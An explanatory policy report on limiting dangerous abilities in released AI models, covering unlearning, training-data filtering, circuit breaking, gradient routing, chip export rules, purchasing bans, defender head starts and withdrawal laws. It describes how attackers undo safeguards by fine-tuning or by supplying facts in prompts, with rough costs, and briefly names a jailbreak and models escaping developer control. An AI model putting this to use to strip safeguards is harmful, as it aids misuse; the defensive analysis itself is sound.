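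A hosting company can also keep both versions. Li, Pan and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the treated model and giving the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This reduces the harm to defenders, and the company can switch back if the treatment turns out to have damaged something important. But the original weights still exist, and a thief who took them would get the full ability.

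Unlearning before release is more useful still for an open-weight model, because every copy then starts without the ability. The developer can run relearning tests and invite outsiders to attack the model before committing to release. The extra expense may be small if the company was going to distil a large model into a cheaper one anyway, since Lee and colleagues point out that it could apply unlearning to the large model before distilling it. If the model hasn't been trained yet, the developer can more simply leave the dangerous material out of the training data.

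## Leaving an ability out before release

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted ability. *Data filtering* removes the relevant documents before training, so the developer has to know in advance which abilities it doesn't want. That is easier for the biology of dangerous viruses than for an unplanned skill, such as Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws.

### Filtering out biology

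In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that didn't know the material behind the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark that researchers also use to test unlearning. (The lead author, Kyle O'Brien, is not the O'Brien who wrote about withdrawing hosted models.)

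A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology papers, and a simple program searched every training document for them. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then read the rest and judged whether each one was about the dangerous subject. A newspaper article that happened to use two of the terms would go to the classifier, which would probably let it through. Because the classifier read so few documents, it used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

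The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main part of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. When the classifier was used on the final-stage documents, it removed only 5 per cent of the total. It therefore classed nearly half of what the strict version discarded at that stage as harmless.

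Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so the researchers kept 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. They also prepared a harder test of 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately instead of presenting the choices together. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than an unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models treated after training with one of the best existing safeguards.

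Filtering did not measurably harm the models' knowledge of 53 subjects outside biology, their common sense or their reading comprehension. A separate test of harmless biology excluded virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with the material the filter targets. A medical student might well consider losing the models' knowledge of those two subjects harmful.

### How much retraining the models withstood

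O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology papers to test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. The models resisted even the longest attack, which used 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples had undone most of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method.

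Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own records would therefore be unlikely to restore knowledge of dangerous biology by accident. This could happen with a model that had only been through unlearning.

The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, it cost

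2 × 17 × $4 = $136

This was a severe test by the standards of earlier research, but a criminal group could easily afford it. Restoring the knowledge in a model of this size probably costs more than $136, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. Running the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost roughly $13,600, though a larger model might need fewer examples.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they became familiar enough with biology to guess better.

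### When the prompt supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An AI agent with a search tool could find such papers itself.

The researchers point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it without the model's help. That is a good answer when the person needs a single fact, but it is less convincing when a novice has fifty papers and can't tell which methods fit together, because a capable model might help with that.

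For a hosted model, this weakness could be useful. A provider could filter the model's training data and then give approved virologists a version connected to a library of specialist papers. Other customers would use the model without it. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply the library, so the arrangement offers no protection.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some methods aim to make a model harder to misuse even when an attacker can change its weights or supply the facts. *Circuit breaking*, one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, changes the model's activations on dangerous text until they are at right angles to what they were before. Suppose a token from a virology paper originally produces the activations (3, 4), and training changes them to (4, −3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives

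3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0

A result of zero means the new activations no longer point even partly in the old direction, so later layers that relied on that direction can't use them. On harmless text, training is meant to keep the activations as they were. A variant called *latent adversarial training* also disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted answers, and trains the model not to give them.

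Circuit breaking and filtering have different weaknesses:

| Challenge | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text | Knowledge stays out | Knowledge soon returns |
| Long fine-tuning on biology papers | Resists well | Fails much sooner |
| Prompt that contains the answer | Model uses it | Model usually can't use it |
| Fine-tuning, then a prompt that contains the answer | Model uses it | Model uses it |

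Using both defenses together helped against prompts containing worked examples and against direct changes to the model's activations. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant text, which anyone who downloads the weights can do.

Other researchers include the attack in the training itself. In its general form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

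max over attacks *a* in A of D(a(θ)) + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after an attacker has retrained it, and D measures how much dangerous ability it then has. The set A contains the attacks the developer simulates, L_retain measures the loss of useful knowledge, and λ sets how much that loss counts. Training alternates between finding the most effective attack in A and adjusting the weights to withstand it.

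Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *Position* that models trained against simulated attacks often fail against attacks they did not meet in training, even ones with only slightly different settings. An attacker who finds that the usual fine-tuning doesn't work can change the learning rate (the size of each training step) and try again. The method also takes a lot of computing, since every round includes a simulated attack. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attacker needs.

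### Weights set aside for deletion

Filtering depends on finding nearly every document that teaches the unwanted ability. If a training set contains a million such documents, a filter that catches 99 per cent still leaves 10,000. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes a different approach. The developer keeps the dangerous documents in the training set but makes the model store what it learns from them in a reserved group of weights, then deletes that group before release. Ordinary training adjusts each weight by a small multiple of its *gradient*, a number that indicates how changing the weight would affect the model's error. Gradient routing adds a switch, m:

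new w_i = old w_i − η × m_i × g_i

Here w_i is a weight, g_i is its gradient and η is the learning rate. On a document labelled as dangerous, m_i is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. With η = 0.01 and a gradient of 2, a reserved weight of 0.50 would fall to 0.48, while an ordinary weight of 0.50 would not change. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The technique may handle unlabelled documents better than filtering does. If the reserved weights already help the model predict text about viruses, the model makes smaller errors on an unlabelled virology paper, so training on that paper changes the ordinary weights less. Cloud and colleagues found that the technique could confine an ability even when they labelled only some of the relevant data.

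A hosting company could also serve both approved users and the public from one training run, whereas filtering would require two. But someone could still teach the public version the subject again, as they could after unlearning, and an ability that draws on the same skills as ordinary work will be hard to confine.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, but the evidence from commercial models is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them or than for tendencies such as using toxic language.

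Besides using the filter, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful uses before releasing it in August 2025, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. This was the test in which the model came close to OpenAI's best hosted model on practical biology. Zhang adds that two rival open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably. Withholding gpt-oss would have done little to keep that kind of knowledge from people who could download one of the others.

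A worst-case test estimates what one kind of attacker could do. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most criminals, so its result could overstate the risk from them. But a state laboratory with secret data might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker's knowledge, money, time and organisation before testing, so that others can see which threats a test covers.

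A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. If OpenAI's fine-tuned model had failed every question, someone with a better method might still have succeeded.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published a rare comparison of a commercial model with and without filtering. On 23 October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. During development, the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising with more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot attributed some of this ability to security material in the general training data and some to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed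 both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

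| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removals, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The share of that gain that filtering prevented was

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17 per cent

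About five-sixths of the improvement remained, most likely because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, write a program, see why it fails and try again. Moonshot was deliberately improving all of these skills because its customers want a good programmer. Filtering out enough programming material to prevent the remaining improvement would probably have ruined the product.

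Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that it gained the ability from broad programming data. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, whatever Moonshot's reason for including them. The second is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since the filters may also have missed some security material.

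Moonshot's experiment could make filtering look less effective than it is. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning, so their models had no earlier ability to build on. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed less prior knowledge. Filtering might have made more difference if the model had needed to find the flaws itself.

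The test was also too easy to separate the two versions well. The unfiltered model succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released model on 81 per cent, so the released model failed twice as often. The gap might be wider on harder targets. The difference could matter to an attacker who needs to chain several exploits together. If an attack required five steps and each succeeded independently at these rates, the unfiltered model would complete it 61 per cent of the time and the released model 35 per cent.

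Real attacks are less regular than that, and the released model is still much better at this work than its predecessor, K3, which was already a concern. When UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, had K3 attack a simulated company network, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

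Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, which is a more modest aim than keeping the ability from spreading. It judged that the released model was still behind the best hosted ones. Anyone who wanted the missing 9.5 points could recover about half of them by downloading DeepSeek's model instead, so C, the cost of the cheapest route to the ability, would hardly change unless DeepSeek filtered its model too.

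Governments may push developers to leave abilities out. China had proposed export controls a week earlier that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. But the removals presumably made its model less useful for that work, since a defender often has to exploit a flaw to find out how serious it is. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence.

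Other people can also train the model further. Moonshot removed security tasks from the reinforcement learning, but a company with its own security tasks could train the model on those. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 20 chips with 141 gigabytes apiece, and fine-tuning needs considerably more memory. Tse and colleagues expect this expense to limit misuse of the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups. But once one such group publishes its retrained model, everyone else can download it and get the ability without paying for the training.

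## Limiting the use of copies that cannot be recalled

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them. Even after thousands of people have downloaded a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, governments can restrict the machines that run it and the businesses that host or buy it, without having to find the surviving copies. They can also protect the targets that a misuser would attack.

### What it takes to run a trillion weights

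A model with a trillion weights, each stored in four bits (half a byte), needs

1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

of memory. A good laptop has 16 to 64 gigabytes. The H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, has 141, so four of them can hold the model with 64 gigabytes to spare. The spare memory stores intermediate results for each conversation. The table assumes 2 gigabytes for a long conversation, although models differ widely, and a rent of $4 per chip per hour.

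| H200 chips | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Conversations at once | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 564 GB | 64 GB | 32 | $16 |
| 8 | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 314 | $32 |
| 256, in groups of 8 | 36,096 GB | 20,096 GB | about 10,000 | $1,024 |

The largest of these services would cost about $9 million a year to run, before staff and other expenses.

A single patient user does not need such chips, because ordinary server memory can also hold the file. The speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read the weights. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, has 501 billion weights but uses 23 billion at a time, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If the trillion-weight model used 40 billion, the machine would have to read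 20 gigabytes for each token. A server that reads 400 gigabytes per second could write up to 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. If the model used all its weights, the same server would write less than one token per second.

The memory requirement therefore excludes people who have only a laptop and don't want to pay a hosting company, and it makes the model expensive to offer to the public. It hardly affects a criminal group with a few thousand dollars. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs. Eight rented chips have enough memory to do that many runs of the trillion-weight model in four batches. If each batch took five hours, the rent would be $640. Runs that share chips slow each other down, so the actual bill might be several times higher, but the group could still afford it.

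Even the hardware barrier weakens quickly, because hardware tends to get cheaper and smaller models become able to do some of the work of larger ones. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and needs about 336 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs came within about seven points of R1 in competition mathematics. It needs 16 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a good gaming graphics card. DeepSeek released the two models together, so the memory needed for that one skill fell by a factor of about 20 on the first day.

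### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government restricts computing power mainly through export controls on chips, but for years these controls had a large gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

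A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies if the owner later moves the chips to this use, and it counts linked data centres as one.

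"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

On the assumptions in the table, 760 chips could run nearly 30,000 conversations with the trillion-weight model at once. Under this part of the rule, a data centre could provide that much computing capacity to Chinese companies without a licence.

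The rule is aimed mainly at training. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its stated purpose of making it harder for these companies to train advanced models on American chips. The limit still leaves room for some training. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, which implies 2.8 million chip-hours. That would take about five months on 760 similar chips, but a leading model in 2026 needs far more computation.

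A company could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. This works well for running a finished model, because each conversation is separate. Training is harder to split up, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule will therefore hinder Moonshot's training of a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro more than it hinders anyone's use of the existing model.

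Many users of surviving copies fall outside the rule. It doesn't stop a European criminal group from renting eight chips or an American company from running Qwen, and it has no effect on Chinese-made chips. Some American chips can still go directly to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell chips such as the H200 there case by case, instead of presuming refusal as it did before, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The official text in the Federal Register (2026) kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so those companies had a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad.

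The government has less control over chips already exported. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May didn't require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using their chips. The November rule gives operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they already serve Chinese companies above the limit. Those that don't obtain one may "face future export restrictions", so the threat works best on operators that expect to need more American chips.

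The same rule formally abolished a control, announced in January 2025 but never enforced, on exporting certain model weights. American policy now relies on restricting hardware and does little to restrict the weights themselves.

Because the new limit counts processing performance rather than the number of chips, faster chips won't loosen it, but better methods will. If they keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, in two years 12 million units will do what takes 96 million today. BIS could lower the limit, but then it would need to check many more small customers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), in a passage quoted by longform.social, describes a similar trend in the use of finished models. As open models need less computing, Chinese industry can use them and collect valuable data without the most advanced chips.

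### Companies that host or buy the models

Businesses are easier to regulate than private users because they have auditors and known addresses. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on machines in the United States, and an assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi, Slashdot reports.

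Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so there was no payment to block or contract to cancel. An order to stop using the model would have to go to the American company or to whoever hosts the model for it.

A host has some of the control that the developer gave up. On its own machines, it can monitor use, limit requests, cut off an abuser or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists all of these as powers the developer loses. A government could require the host to use these powers, but customers who disliked the supervision could move to a foreign host or buy their own machines.

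The two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that removing this kind of foreign technology once it is embedded "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars".

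Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports this as a forecast for AI models too. In the chairmen's foreword, however, the years and billions describe the earlier cases, which the chairmen fear AI will repeat. For AI specifically, they estimate that replacing a model's descendants "can take months of work" after someone has found them. Finding them may well take longer. A Huawei radio stays on its tower with a label on it, but a supplier may have renamed a model, fine-tuned it and built it into a product without disclosing its origin.

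For this reason, one of the report's 12 recommendations is an AI *bill of materials*, a list of the models inside a product. Others are to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

Zhou describes two bans on government use that Congress was already considering, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would require federal agencies to remove Chinese models and stop buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would also cover "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation. This would prevent a supplier from avoiding the ban by changing a few weights, but enforcing it against a distilled model would require proving which model it was distilled from.

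The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

The best argument for acting early is that a company can avoid a model much more cheaply than it can remove one. Dependence may also become expensive. The chairmen note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Existing copies would keep working, but their users might not get the next version. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies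 will always ignore security to cut costs. If he is right, companies won't solve the problem voluntarily.

A ban would also take away a cheap and useful tool. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American strategy spares companies from choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Security teams face the same choice. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model during the July attack, and a wide ban would have forced it to look for another model in an emergency.

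In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese-made security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on buying such models would not have stopped the attacker, because criminals don't follow purchasing rules.

Purchasing bans therefore do much more to limit dependence on China than to raise C (the cost of the cheapest way to get an ability) for people who intend harm. The chairmen's plan for American open-weight models has the same limitation. It would give companies an alternative to Qwen, but it would also add to the copies that nobody can recall.

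How long a ban works depends on enforcement and the alternatives to the banned model. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can run a banned model on their own machines, where no outside host would notice it. But if American models become as cheap and as good as the banned ones, companies will have little reason to break the rules.

### Giving defenders a head start

An attacker needs more than a capable model. Breaking into a hospital's network requires a flaw that nobody has repaired, and a biological attack requires physical materials. If D is the cost of everything other than the AI ability, then

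total cost of an attack = C + D

Cheap copies can push C close to zero, but defenders can still raise D. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for such preparation alongside safeguards on the models. They want specialists in the fields most at risk to lead it, and suggest that AI safety institutes warn them early about new abilities. The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty already has a scientific board that studies new technology in this way.

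Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its Mythos models, is an attempt to raise D before C falls. Its members can look for flaws in important software and get them repaired while few attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the head start lasted about five months. In September, according to the House chairmen, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing could remove that model's safeguards.

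How much defenders can achieve in that time depends on how fast they make repairs. Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still open is

share left = 2^(−t/h)

| Time to repair half the flaws | Left after 5 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 31% | 10% |
| 12 months | 75% | 56% |

A browser maker that can send updates to every user may be close to the first row. Hospital equipment and factory controllers are probably closer to the last, or worse. Repairing flaws four times as fast would help their owners more than doubling the head start from five months to ten. It would leave 31 per cent of the flaws open after five months, compared with 56 per cent after ten months at the old pace. Funding maintainers and making updates easier may therefore help more than restricting the model for longer.

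A repair also has to reach the software's users. Publishing one can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so users who put off the update may be in more danger than before.

Early access gives the chosen defenders the ability at once but leaves the rest behind the attackers. In Commey's model of restricted access, about 33 per cent of sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute after five months, compared with 25 per cent of defenders. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may be among the defenders left out, and would then depend on someone with early access to find and report its flaws.

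Giving more organisations access to a model helps more defenders but makes a leak more likely. If each of the roughly 160 organisations on Anthropic's list for Mythos had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its access secure, the chance that all of them did so would be about 85 per cent. A failure with Mythos would usually be reversible, because the organisations use a hosted model and Anthropic can cut off a compromised account.

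Interruptions in access also shorten the head start. The government's order in June left Glasswing members without Mythos 5 for two weeks, nearly a tenth of the five months. Members who could switch to another model will have lost less.

Screening DNA orders works at a later point, when someone tries to buy the material. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a hosted model, a leaked copy or a textbook. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening because AI is making expert knowledge easier to get.

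If 19 out of 20 DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer will look for the one that doesn't. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, and that DNA goes unscreened unless the manufacturers build screening into the machines. The lists of dangerous sequences used for screening need regular revision, since better models may help people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones.

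Of these measures, repairing software is the least weakened by cheaper computing, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed, however little it costs to run an old model. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, and better models will find old flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders need a head start with each generation of models. DNA screening should also keep working as AI gets cheaper, as long as making DNA remains a specialised business that governments can supervise.

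Defenders can do little to strengthen the targets of some AI capabilities. The models that Civitai deleted in 2025 could produce sexual images of real people, who cannot be protected by repairing a flaw or having a supplier refuse an order. Their protection depends mostly on websites and hosting companies refusing to carry the models or the images, and on laws that punish the people who make them.

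## What a reversibility requirement could enforce

Laws against misuse usually apply only after someone has caused harm. A *reversibility requirement* would apply earlier, by making developers ensure that they can withdraw an AI model or ability after releasing it. Lawmakers have written several versions of this requirement. The wording matters because any developer can switch off its own service, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of a released model file.

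### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. Article 3 defines a *withdrawal* as any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A *recall* is any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once other organisations have it.

Suppose the publisher of an open-weight model had to withdraw and recall it. The publisher could withdraw the model by deleting its download page, but a recall would require contacting everyone who might hold a copy. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, however, so a publisher that sincerely asked every user to delete the file could argue that it had carried out a recall even if nobody complied.

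These definitions cover AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The general-purpose *models* inside them fall under another part of the law. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a model's provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article doesn't explain what recalling a model involves. A court would probably use the definition for systems, but a provider could still dispute whether its duty extends to copies that other companies host or have fine-tuned.

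Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. As adopted, the Act gave providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to meet their obligations.

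The procedure is slower than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026, when it had 90 minutes to act. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety law, including at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is urgent. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

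### California's full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer".

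Earlier drafts were broader, and developers of open models feared that the law would hold them responsible for copies they couldn't reach. The final wording removed that fear, but it also made the shutdown requirement much less effective. A company could have published a model's weights and later met the requirement by turning off its own machines, while thousands of other people kept running the model.

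SB 1047 would have dealt with open release mainly by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It would also have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for changes other people might make to the model. Developers would therefore have had to consider misuse of the weights before publishing them.

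Another provision might have stopped some copies outside the developer's control. It required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, but only for customers using enough computing power to train one of the largest models. The criminal group with eight rented chips would have been using far too little for the provision to apply.

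For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill set a maximum penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant up to $10 million, then up to $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

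California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on leading AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws help a government learn that something has gone wrong, but they don't focus on withdrawing the model responsible.

### Orders to destroy a model

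The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made companies destroy models.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app used face recognition without proper consent and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models built from users' face data |
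| WW, 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission | The children's data and any models built with it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images and any models built from them |

Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete the images they had received and anything they had made from them.

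The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own written confirmation. Everalbum had to delete its models within 90 days and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records and interview staff if it doubts such a statement, but it doesn't search every disk. This is reasonable for an established business, whose executives have a lot to lose by lying, but it wouldn't work on an anonymous user who downloaded a model from a torrent.

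The Everalbum case is a precedent for destroying a model, but it didn't roll back a capability. The company, which had changed its name to Paravision, said it had already released a new face-recognition model that used none of the app users' data. It could delete the old model and keep selling the same kind of product. That was acceptable because the FTC wanted to stop the company from profiting from data it should not have had, not to make face recognition harder to get.

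### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic published a plan for federal regulation on 10 June 2026, two days before the government ordered the company to restrict Fable 5. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the plan to aircraft testing because the government could block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. OpenAI's rival plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, would require a government body to evaluate each new model before release but would not let it block the release. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

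By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

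Because the draft covers use as well as release, it would apply to models that people already rely on. The June order would probably not have met its standard, since the jailbreak in question revealed several software flaws that older models could also find. Anthropic benefits from a standard that would have spared it, but its customers would also benefit because they would be less likely to lose a model over a minor problem. The standard's main weakness is the word "imminent". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be dangerous for a year before any particular attack looked imminent.

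*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

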